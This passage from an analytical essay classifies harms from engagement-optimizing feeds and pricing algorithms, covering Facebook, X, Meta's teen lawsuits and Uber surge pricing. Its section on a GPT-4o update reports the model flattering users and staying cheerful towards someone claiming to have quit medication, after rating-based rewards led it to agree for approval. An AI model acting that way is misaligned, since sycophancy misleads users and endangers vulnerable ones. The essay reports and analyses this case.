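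The compulsive use becomes an intended harm once the firm knows that some of its revenue comes from it and still prefers 8 to 5.5, because the extra compulsive revenue is then part of the reason for its choice. While the firm thought that all its revenue came from contented users, it could not have chosen w to keep people hooked, although its program was already exploiting them.

Some lawyers would say the firm intends the outsiders' loss too, because they count almost certain side effects as indirectly, or obliquely, intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) aims to add oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach. Under the doctrine of double effect, however, the two harms would remain distinct.

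### The gap between actual and achievable benefit

The rental platform's two designs illustrated the measure of externalities in *POTs*. In its general form, Kulynych and colleagues have a provider choose a setting θ, which gives it a utility U(θ) and gives society a benefit B(θ). The provider works from its own estimate of that benefit, B̂(θ). It considers the settings at which it can't improve U or B̂ without reducing the other, and picks the one with the highest B̂. Call this θ*, and let θ° be the setting it would have picked had it known the true B. The externality is:

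ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

For the invented feed, θ is w and B is 10w − w². If the provider forgets outsiders, it estimates the social benefit as 16w − w² and sets w to 8 instead of 5. ΔB is then 16 − 25 = −9. This loss of 9 is smaller than the 48 that outsiders lose, and even than the 18 they would have been spared at w = 5, because ΔB also counts what the firm gains from the higher setting. With the original code, ΔB is −25, but 16 of that loss comes from a mistake that hurts the firm too. ΔB therefore combines misspecification with what economists would call an externality.

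A provider with incomplete knowledge may leave out people who don't use the system, as the rental platform did with the neighbours, or misjudge the needs of the people it does consider. In Kulynych and colleagues' example, a policing program that equalizes false alarms across districts may still send too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods.

Small errors do little damage, however. For a class of smoothly curved utility functions, Kulynych and colleagues estimate that the gap grows roughly with the square of the error. In the invented feed, a provider that thinks outsiders lose 4w chooses 6, and ΔB is only −1. ΔB is −4 if it thinks they lose 2w and −9 if it thinks they lose nothing. Regulators can also tolerate small errors, since a charge of 4 or 8 instead of 6 would leave society only 1 worse off.

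Full knowledge doesn't help if the system's goal is harmful. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system that recognizes faces of every skin colour equally well but still invades the whole population's privacy. The formula can miss such a harm. Suppose outsiders lose 20w and the feed can't run with w below 1. Society's payoff is then −4w − w², so a well-informed and well-meaning provider sets w at 1, and society loses 5. ΔB is zero because no better setting exists, though society would be better off without the feed. The comparison has to include the option of not building the system, which Korinek and Balwit think may be the right choice for many forms of mass surveillance.

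An uncooperative provider knows the true social benefit and ignores it. It also chooses 8, with the same ΔB of −9 as the provider that forgot outsiders. Better information would correct the forgetful provider's choice but not the uncooperative one's. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers too often assume providers will fix their systems once they have the tools. It calls for regulation, taxation and democratic governance to make providers take account of the harm, and suggests that people affected by a system should otherwise be able to resist it from outside.

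Kulynych and colleagues worked out how the town of Leonia, New Jersey, could do this to Waze. By their estimate, Waze sends cars through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. If the town made the right streets take up to 75% longer to drive, it could keep the cars out until traffic slowed to 19 miles an hour. Residents' own journeys would also take longer, and the cars would probably go through other towns.

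This kind of resistance can be wasteful. Suppose outsiders could destroy 6 of the firm's revenue for each unit of w. The firm would choose 5, as it does under the charge, and outsiders would lose 18 less than at w = 8. But nobody would receive the 30 that the charge would have raised, so society's payoff would be −5, compared with 16 if outsiders had done nothing.

### What the example hides

Real firms and regulators don't have a formula for any of these payoffs, but the firm's is easier to measure. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. This reduced time spent and advertising impressions. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform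 similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic content fell by 27%, and usage fell by 35%. Since a random feed removes all personalization, turning down a single weight would probably reduce usage less.

The tradeoff also depends on the design. Northwestern University (2026) described a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. A firm that found such a design could reduce harm to outsiders without making the tradeoff in the example. But none of these results gives a monetary value for what outsiders lose.

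People would also disagree about that price. Suppose half the public thinks outsiders lose 4w and the other half thinks they lose 8w. The best setting is 6 for the first group and 4 for the second, but both groups prefer 6 to 8 and 8 to 10. Korinek and Balwit would call a system socially misaligned only if it goes against preferences that society generally agrees on. By that standard, 8 is too high, and any setting from 4 to 6 is open to argument. Adding up dollars also leaves out who loses them. If outsiders are the worst-off people in society and we care only about the worst-off, w should be zero.

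Finally, harm may not increase linearly with w. Suppose outsiders lose nothing when w is 6 or less, and 40 when it is higher. Correcting the code would then prevent none of the harm, because outsiders lose 40 whether w is 10 or 8. Capping w at 6 would give society its highest payoff, 60. The charge of 6 would lead the firm to lower w to 5, making society's payoff 5 lower than under the cap.

Solferino (2026), in *Platform-Driven Hate Speech*, models a threshold of this kind by treating hate speech as an infection that a platform's amplification makes more contagious. Hate speech dies out if each spreader recruits fewer than one other person on average, and otherwise it persists. In the model, the government taxes each unit of amplification. But with Solferino's values, each spreader initially recruits two others even without amplification, so the tax can reduce hate speech but not end it.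 Solferino also argues that strong amplification can lock a population into a high level of hate speech after a temporary shock. That result is doubtful because it requires several possible lasting levels, and another proof in the paper allows only one.

Harm can also depend on how people respond to each other. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated users who could cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and who asked a recommender for new contacts when someone cheated. These requests counted as engagement, so recommending cheats increased it. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement generally left fewer users cooperating than those trained to encourage cooperation, but in one version about half the users still cooperated at the end.

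## Which category platform harms fit

Nobody outside a real platform has figures as complete as those for the invented feed. Outsiders rely on leaked documents, audits of what users see, and evidence that companies hand over in lawsuits. This material often shows what a system maximized and whom it harmed, but it is weaker evidence of what the firm intended.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after three days because it flattered users. The flattery was probably an exploited effect rather than a simple side effect, even though OpenAI had not asked for it. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so a model that learns from ratings can get more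 reward by agreeing.

The harm caused by the flattery is a better candidate for a side effect in the strict sense. According to a commentary on jasmi.news, users tested the model by telling it that they had stopped taking their medication and believed they were Jesus Christ, and its replies stayed cheerful. If a real patient took such encouragement seriously and fell ill, her illness would not raise the rating she had already given. Most of the harm would fall on the patient, who is a counterparty, and some would fall on her family.

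Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its evaluations and user trials looked good, and later called that the wrong decision. The testers' unease was too vague to count as knowledge of a harm, so it is easier to argue that OpenAI was careless than that it accepted the harm.

The commentary on jasmi.news places the conflict outside the model, between OpenAI's product goals and what users would want on reflection, because OpenAI was able to make the model less obsequious and did. That conflict explains how flattery got through tests that measured approval. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the flattery, since the company gave up whatever approval it was gaining. However, public mockery had by then made the update harder to keep.

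### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in the Facebook Files that a like earned a post one point, a reshare or an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty. Under those weights, a post with 100 likes and 2 substantial comments scores 160, while one with 20 likes and 10 substantial comments scores 320. Facebook said it wanted people to spend more time interacting with friends and less time passively watching. According to the *Journal*, the company also wanted to reverse a decline in commenting and posting.

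Facebook's researchers then found that misinformation and toxic posts were especially common among reshares, and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed their posts to suit the formula. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

When a post makes people angry enough to comment, the anger earns the post points, so it is an exploited effect. The damage to Polish politics earns no points of its own, and it is also an externality because it reaches voters who have never used Facebook.

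Facebook adopted some fixes and refused others. It stopped boosting posts it expected to spread through long chains of reshares, at first only on civic and health topics. When staff proposed extending the change, one of them reported that Zuckerberg would not approve it if there was a material tradeoff with the interactions the formula counted. Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages, from the equivalent of five likes to zero in September 2020. According to the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

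The firm in the invented example behaves the same way. It corrects its code when that raises its payoff and stops where further reductions would cost it money. Once Facebook knew of the harm and turned down a workable fix, it accepted whatever harm the fix would have prevented. Whether it intended that harm depends on where the lost interactions would have come from. If most were harmless reshares among friends, Facebook kept the boost to preserve them. But Facebook was using people's anger as a means to get interactions if it knew that most of them came from angry people. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but doesn't rule out that its formula made them worse.

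### Posts that X's users dislike

X also ranks posts by predicted engagement, and an angry reply counts as engagement just as a friendly one does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited the feed in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. They collected posts from the ranked feeds of 806 users, along with posts the same users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

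Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study in which researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. They scored the posts in each user's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

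Both studies are good evidence that what the feed maximizes differs from what its users want. Neither shows misspecification, because X might be content with the engagement. The studies do suggest how the system increases its score. If a post gets a reply by making the reader angry, her anger is an exploited effect. A lasting dislike of her opponents is a side effect, unless it makes her more likely to engage later.

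Evidence that people see hostile posts also isn't evidence that their opinions change. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change on X in 2024, moving posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up or down in people's feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made participants about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

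These results are compatible because a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much political and untrustworthy content people see, and the effects may cancel out. Piccardi's experiment is better evidence that hostile posts themselves have an effect, though a small one over a short period.

The Stanford researchers built a browser extension that ranks posts by a user's stated values. They acknowledge that it could produce feeds that merely echo her tastes. Such a feed would serve the user better by her own account, but it wouldn't necessarily benefit anyone else.

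### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. It banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If they were less certain, it charged the advertiser more.

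Suppose the systems correctly assign a 90% chance of fraud to each of 1,000 advertisers. About 900 of them are frauds, and under this rule all 1,000 can keep advertising at a higher price. Like the charge on the invented feed, the higher price discourages the harmful activity. But Meta collects the money, whereas a government could pass it to the victims.

Who counts as an outsider depends on the transaction. When Meta sells an advertisement to a scammer, the person who loses her savings to the scam is not part of that sale, so her loss is an externality of it. But she is also a user who could have avoided the advertisement by leaving Facebook, which makes her a counterparty of the platform. A bank that refunds her, or a celebrity whose face the scammer used, is an outsider to both transactions.

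Meta's revenue from scam advertisements also depends on the harm, because scammers who never took anyone's money would soon stop buying advertisements. A factory's revenue doesn't depend on its smoke in this way. That dependence alone doesn't show that Meta intends the fraud, since a firm could choose a high threshold for bans to protect honest advertisers from mistakes. The more damaging evidence is that, according to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. If Meta left fraudulent advertisers in place to stay under that limit, it kept them for the revenue they brought in.

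Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman said the documents gave a selective view, the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. On either account, Meta knew that many scams remained and it had ways to remove more of them, so at least some of the fraud was an accepted harm.

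### Mistaken removals

Automated moderation makes the opposite mistake when it removes posts that broke no rule. In January 2025 Meta said it had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten removals may have been errors. The person who loses a post or an account is usually a counterparty, and would-be readers lose something too. If the moderation program's objective counts only the violations it catches, a wrongful removal is a side effect. If the objective also penalizes wrongful removals, they are part of a tradeoff the firm chose. In both cases, they are an accepted harm once the firm knows the error rate and does nothing to reduce it.

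### What Meta maximized for teenagers

The court cases over young users have produced a fuller record than any of these disputes. Much of the evidence appears in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), in which Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the state's case against Meta. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, explained that Meta ranks posts by predicted engagement for everyone, including teenagers. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 described teen ranking as "especially driven by engagement terms".

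According to an earlier presentation, from August 2022, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% were online at hours likely to displace sleep. An hour of scrolling at two in the morning raises the engagement score as much as an hour in the afternoon, so late-night use is an exploited effect if the feed or its notifications prolong it. The resulting tiredness is a side effect, unless it makes teenagers scroll more.

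The same formula affected which accounts Instagram recommended to its users. In internal tests Meta ran in June 2019, people who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts and for photographs of teenagers. Staff reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is little girls. Contact between an adult and a child can raise predicted engagement, so optimizing for engagement can promote such contact. Any abuse that follows adds nothing to the system's objective, and the abuser is also responsible for it, but Meta knew from its tests what its recommendations were doing.

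### Was compulsive use a means?

The judge found that Meta knew about compulsive use. A 2018 internal report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In May 2020, staff summarized research on adolescent brains, including the late maturation of the parts responsible for judgment and foresight. They warned that teenagers' appetite for novelty and reward makes them very vulnerable.

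Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. If the 7.4% figure held there, roughly 14,000 of them were losing sleep, and a firm with that research could be practically certain that some were.

Lost sleep is therefore a strong candidate for an accepted harm, but intention is harder to show. The 2020 presentation included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. Béjar said more bluntly at a later trial in Oakland that Meta makes no money from people who step away from the product (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

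Both pieces of evidence show that Meta earns money from the time users spend on its platforms, but neither distinguishes the teenager who enjoys a notification from the one who wishes she could ignore it. The compulsive use would be a means only if Meta kept a feature partly to gain the minutes that the second teenager regrets. The best evidence of this would be an experiment in which Meta tried a design that let the second teenager stop without bothering the first, and rejected it because time spent fell.

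Narayanan testified that Meta could instead ask users more often what they value, give more weight to safety and wellbeing, or measure value over a longer period than its usual short experiments. These alternatives undercut any claim that the harm was unavoidable, but they don't show why a company declined them. Meta and the other companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people and say they have acted to make the platforms safe.

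### What the juries and the judge decided

Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles returned verdicts on consecutive days in March 2026, and Biedscheid gave his nuisance ruling in August, each deciding something different.

| Finding | What it required | What it implies about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (Los Angeles) | Lack of reasonable care that substantially contributed to the harm | The firm may have intended it, accepted it or never noticed it |
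| Malice, oppression or fraud (Los Angeles) | Much worse conduct than carelessness | Conscious disregard of safety can be enough |
| Unfair practices (New Mexico) | Misleading young users or taking unfair advantage of them | The firm need not have wanted anyone hurt |
| Public nuisance (New Mexico) | A substantial contribution to a harm to the public | Closest to an externality |

### Carelessness and conscious disregard

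In the Los Angeles case, brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., jurors were asked whether Meta knew or should "reasonably have known" that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) records that they answered yes. The answer would be the same whether a firm had studied the danger for years or had never investigated it. The jurors also found that Meta had failed to give an adequate warning and that this failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.

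According to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, the jury split 10–2 on negligence. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, which owns YouTube, and divided the $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions.

Punitive damages required more than negligence. On a separate *Verdict Form* for damages, the jurors found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The legal meaning of "malice" is broader than the everyday one. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines it as either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, or despicable conduct carried on with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. The hunter who sees that he may well hit the king and shoots anyway could meet the second definition without wanting the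 king dead.

The jurors did not have to say which of the three they had found, or which kind of malice, so their verdict is consistent with an accepted harm and doesn't establish an intended one. The verdict also bears on who knew, because California law allows punitive damages against a company for its employees' conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part, approved, or knew in advance and consciously disregarded the danger. This requirement is close to the rule that a firm counts as knowing of a harm once someone with authority over the product knows of it.

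The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, let the verdict stand in June. Meta appealed in July and maintains that no single app can be blamed for something as complex as teenagers' mental health (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). Google also said it would appeal, arguing that the case misunderstands YouTube, which it describes as a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

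### Misleading people about a danger

The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's Unfair Practices Act. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, reported that the jurors found that Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health". Biedscheid's description of the same trial supports a narrower conclusion. According to Biedscheid, the evidence concerned Meta's platforms and their risks, and whether Meta had misrepresented them by what it said or left out.

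To count violations, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if informed. They settled on 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each. That count could include a girl who joined without knowing the risks and came to no harm, but it would exclude one who suffered badly and would have joined even if informed.

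According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*, the law permits that penalty for each wilful violation. The wilful act is the unfair or deceptive practice. A company can deliberately mislead parents about a harm that it regrets and would remove if it lost nothing by doing so. It then hides the harm to keep the parents' trust or their children's attention.

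Such a finding still matters for classifying the harm. A firm that lies about a danger usually knows of it, which is evidence that it accepted the harm. The lie also weakens any claim that users agreed to the risk. The jury also found, Newsday reported, that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerabilities and inexperience. That comes closer to using people as a means, in Quinn's sense of direct agency, though profiting from a child's inexperience is still different from wanting her to suffer.

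A second New Mexico case distinguishes lying from harming more clearly. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and an investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reports that the court then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal. A jury can find that Meta lied about how it handles hate speech without finding that Meta wanted more of it. The penalty is more than 4,000 times the Los Angeles award, so the size of a judgment is a poor guide to how far a firm intended harm.

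### The comparison with a factory

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* reported that Biedscheid likened Meta's platforms to factories, a comparison that fits the externality category. Several of the harms he described affect people who may never open Instagram. Teachers lose lesson time to students' phones. One witness described effects on siblings, friends and parents, and another described children with psychiatric emergencies sleeping in hospital corridors until a bed is free.

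Automated moderation also creates work for the police and the courts, while Meta saves the cost of reviewers. Meta sends reports of suspected child exploitation to the authorities, many without a human check. The commander of the state's unit for internet crimes against children testified that his officers need a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports because no person at Meta has looked at them, and that most of the reports are useless.

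But the factory comparison covers only part of the harm. A factory's neighbours breathe its smoke without doing business with it, whereas the teenagers at the centre of the case are Meta's own users. Their compulsive use is a counterparty harm, an internality or both. Of the $567 million Meta must pay, $420 million is for treatment services for young people, many of whom will presumably be users. The nuisance ruling therefore combines harms that an economist would classify separately.

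Knowledge also matters less in the New Mexico decree than in the Los Angeles punitive award. Biedscheid found that Meta had "knowingly designed" its platforms for engagement, even where this harmed teenagers. But IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* points out that only the statutory version of public nuisance requires knowledge, so the finding was not essential to the outcome. A firm can owe money for a nuisance regardless of what it knew or intended, as it can owe a tax on pollution.

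Biedscheid wanted to reduce the nuisance rather than eliminate it, without making Meta's platforms unworkable or uncompetitive. He accepted that the platforms help people keep in touch, give members of marginalized groups a community and bring customers to small businesses. He held Meta responsible only for its contribution to the nuisance. An economist looking for the efficient amount of harm would weigh the same things.

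A fixed payment is a weak way to do this, though. Like the tax on profit in the invented example, it doesn't change which setting is best for the firm, unless the firm expects to pay again. The two New Mexico awards for harm to young people total $942 million, less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Biedscheid also ordered changes, including clearer information for users and better tools for estimating their age. Meta said it would appeal.

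### Do the feeds cause the harm?

All of this assumes that the platforms do harm, and the evidence is better for some claims than for others. Teenagers' mental health has worsened. In New Mexico, the rate of major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. It is harder to establish how much of the increase comes from social media, and how much of that comes from Meta.

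Some of the figures before the court were correlations. New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. But unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, and a difficult home could cause both.

Zachary Ward, an expert witness in health science, tried to isolate social media's effect on mental health. He adjusted the state's 2023 survey data for other influences it recorded, and drew on medical studies with strong designs. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that they would not have without social media, and that social media accounts for 21% of those with any mental health concern. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of this age group has a concern, so the category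 must include many mild cases. His adjustments also can't remove influences that the survey didn't measure.

The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow adolescents over time point to social media as a cause of depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and less depressed. In its defence, Meta used a more cautious 2023 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The report also mentioned other proposed explanations for the decline in adolescents' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

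These positions are closer than they sound. An average effect can be near zero while some children gain friends and others lose sleep. A court deciding whether Instagram harmed K.G.M. doesn't need to know the national average and couldn't answer the question from it. New Mexico's claim concerned a whole population, so it depended much more on estimates like Ward's.

Meta's point about single apps also has some merit. A 2024 Pew survey before the court found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The state's own representative named several other companies that had contributed to the harm, and said that criminals who blackmail children with intimate images mainly use Snapchat. But the law doesn't require a sole cause. The Los Angeles jury had to find only a substantial factor, and Biedscheid ruled that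 Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to the crisis. The other causes matter more in deciding how much a firm should pay than in deciding whether it should pay at all.

### Paint drying on Instagram

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore sued over features such as autoplay and endless scroll. Mike Masnick, who has often criticized Meta, attacks this approach in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with the same features where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted or sue, so the harm comes from the content. He fears that courts will now treat any decision about how to present users' posts as a defective design, even on small forums.

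The thought experiment shows that the features do no harm without appealing content, but not that the content would do as much harm without the features. If a boy stays up late watching videos on autoplay, but would have stopped at midnight with autoplay off, then both autoplay and the videos caused his lost sleep. An experiment could measure autoplay's contribution by turning it off and leaving the videos unchanged.

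Masnick's objection is much stronger against ranking. Ranking posts means choosing which content people see, so an experimenter can't change the ranking and keep the content the same. When Instagram recommends a harmful post because its system predicts that someone will comment, the user who wrote the post and the company that promoted it both contribute to the harm. Describing what the coded objective rewards can explain the company's part, but legislators and appeal courts have to decide whether the company should be liable for it.

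### Limits in place of verdicts

No other individual's claim in Los Angeles has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second trial began in October. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Snap, the last company left, settled on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A settlement can reflect the cost of a trial or fear of bad publicity, so these settlements are weak evidence of who was right.

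The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes the terms, which needed a federal judge's approval. Teenagers would generally be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta would have to offer them an unpersonalized feed and hide like counts by default. The company admits no wrongdoing, and the agreement sets no general standard of care for other cases.

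Those terms fit the harms better than the labels in the lawsuits do. A night-time block protects sleep whether the lost sleep was a side effect, an accepted harm or part of a plan. It also helps a student who can't leave while her friends stay, because it takes them all off at the same time, though only from Meta's apps.

About 30% of Meta's money, $5.3 billion, will reach the states only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum between them, Ortutay and Chan reported. The condition serves Meta's interests because Meta pays less if its rivals refuse. It also addresses a real difficulty, since teenagers whose time is limited on only one platform may move to a competitor and sleep no better.

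## Which category pricing harms fit

A pricing program earns money from the price itself, so much of what an overcharged buyer loses goes to the firm. Most pricing harms therefore fit poorly under both "side effect" and "externality", though several real cases include one or the other. A feed, by contrast, earns money from people's attention, and any harm it does them is usually separate from that.

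### Where the buyers' money goes

Suppose buyers want q = 10 − p units of a product when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs $2 to make. If each buyer wants one unit, the keenest would pay almost $10, the next a little less, and so on down to nothing. If competition holds the price at $2, buyers take 8 units. Their surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, is half of 8 × 8, or $32.

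A monopolist earns (p − 2)(10 − p), which is highest at a price of $6.

| Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Firm's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (competition) | 8 | $32 | $0 | $32 |
| $6 (monopoly) | 4 | $8 | $16 | $24 |

The higher price costs buyers $24. The firm receives $16 of that, because it still sells 4 units and makes $4 on each. Nobody receives the other $8, which is the surplus from 4 sales that no longer happen, to people who value the product at more than the $2 it costs to make but less than $6.

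The monopolist's entire profit comes from the buyers' $16, so this part of their loss is not a by-product like a factory's smoke. The buyers are also parties to the sale, so their loss is counterparty harm. Market power, the ability to keep a price above the competitive level, causes this harm, and the $16 transfer was the target of the coded objective.

The missing $8 is harder to classify. The profit formula gives no weight to the people who go without, and the firm gains nothing from their going without. It would sell to them for $4 if it could keep the price the same for everyone else. Their loss is therefore a side effect in the strict sense. Because they bought nothing, they are, like the rejected job applicant, neither clearly counterparties nor clearly outsiders.

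The kind of tax that works well on pollution would make an overcharge worse, because a monopolist already sells too little. With a tax of $2 per unit, the monopolist would raise its price to $7 and sell 3 units, leaving buyers with a surplus of $4.50. More competition, a price cap or a refund would help buyers more.

### Surge pricing during a siege

A price that changes with demand can be good for buyers. Suppose 100 people want a ride on a wet evening at the usual fare of $20, but only 60 drivers are working. Forty people get no ride, and they may be the ones who need it most. If a $30 fare brings out 20 more drivers and leads 20 people to take the bus, all 80 who still want a ride get one. The benefit depends on the extra drivers, because without them the higher fare only changes who gets the 60 rides and what they pay.

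In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's business district, and people rushed to leave the area. Uber's fares reached four times their earlier level, according to CNN Money (2014). An Uber spokesperson said that surge pricing remained in place only to encourage more drivers to pick people up.

Uber changed its position quickly. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) explained for the company that surge pricing starts automatically when demand exceeds the supply of cars. Uber had not stopped it immediately, which Curran called "the wrong decision". The company then gave free rides out of the district and refunded the higher fares from earlier in the day.

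Surge pricing during the siege is the best candidate for a side effect among the pricing cases, but only part of the harm qualifies. The high fare was intended, in the sense that the program was designed to raise fares when cars are scarce. But the program counted only riders and cars, so it couldn't distinguish a siege from a stadium concert. It gave no weight to charging frightened people four times the usual fare, or to leaving behind those who couldn't pay it.

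Uber's refunds suggest that the objective was misspecified from the firm's own point of view. The evidence is imperfect, because critics on Twitter were already calling the fares shameful and Uber would have lost customers by keeping the money. Curran also wrote that Uber "certainly did not intend" to act against the public interest. That is plausible except for the hours when Uber knew about the fares and defended them. During that time the company accepted the harm, perhaps because it believed more drivers would come.

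After Sydney, Uber could no longer call the effect unforeseen. When attackers struck London in June 2017, it suspended surge pricing at about 10:50 p.m., nearly an hour after the attack began, and promised to refund all fares in the affected areas (Fortune, 2017). Uber said it acted as soon as it heard of the attack. This kind of fix depends on someone hearing the news, because the pricing formula still doesn't distinguish an attack from a concert.

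These episodes don't refute the case for surge pricing. After a bombing in New York, Fortune (2016) observed that Uber's argument about attracting drivers makes sense in market theory. But a firm can pay drivers extra without charging riders extra, and it can probably afford to in an emergency that lasts a few hours.

### Fares that follow the neighbourhood

In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (2021), Pandey and Caliskan studied about 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago. Fares tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty and younger people. The companies keep their pricing formulas secret, so the study doesn't show what produced this pattern.

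A program can produce such a pattern without any data on race. Suppose a ride costs $2 to provide, and demand at a price of p dollars is 10 − p in a neighbourhood with a train station and 14 − p in one without. A program that maximizes profit charges $6 near the station and $8 away from it. If most people near the station are white and most people in the other neighbourhood are not, fares will differ by race.

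The racial gap in fares is a side effect, because the fares would not change if the residents of the two neighbourhoods swapped homes and the demand for rides in each place stayed the same. But if the city built a train station in the second neighbourhood, charging $8 there would no longer serve the program's objective. The program is exploiting people's lack of alternatives, and race is an unweighted variable that happens to correlate with that lack.

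The firm has no financial reason to close the gap, because charging $6 in the second neighbourhood would reduce its profit there from $36 to $32. It may also not know about the pattern until someone outside checks. Pandey and Caliskan could check because Chicago requires the companies to publish trip data.

Higher fares might instead reflect higher costs, for instance if drivers have to travel further to reach a neighbourhood or return from it empty. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need data on costs as well as fares.

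An unweighted variable can harm drivers too. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), another study of Chicago, warns that customer ratings can carry racial bias into drivers' earnings even when the pricing algorithm doesn't use race. It suggests that platforms compensate drivers for the bias, but says researchers still need to establish whether the effect on earnings amounts to wage discrimination.

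### Programs that learn not to compete

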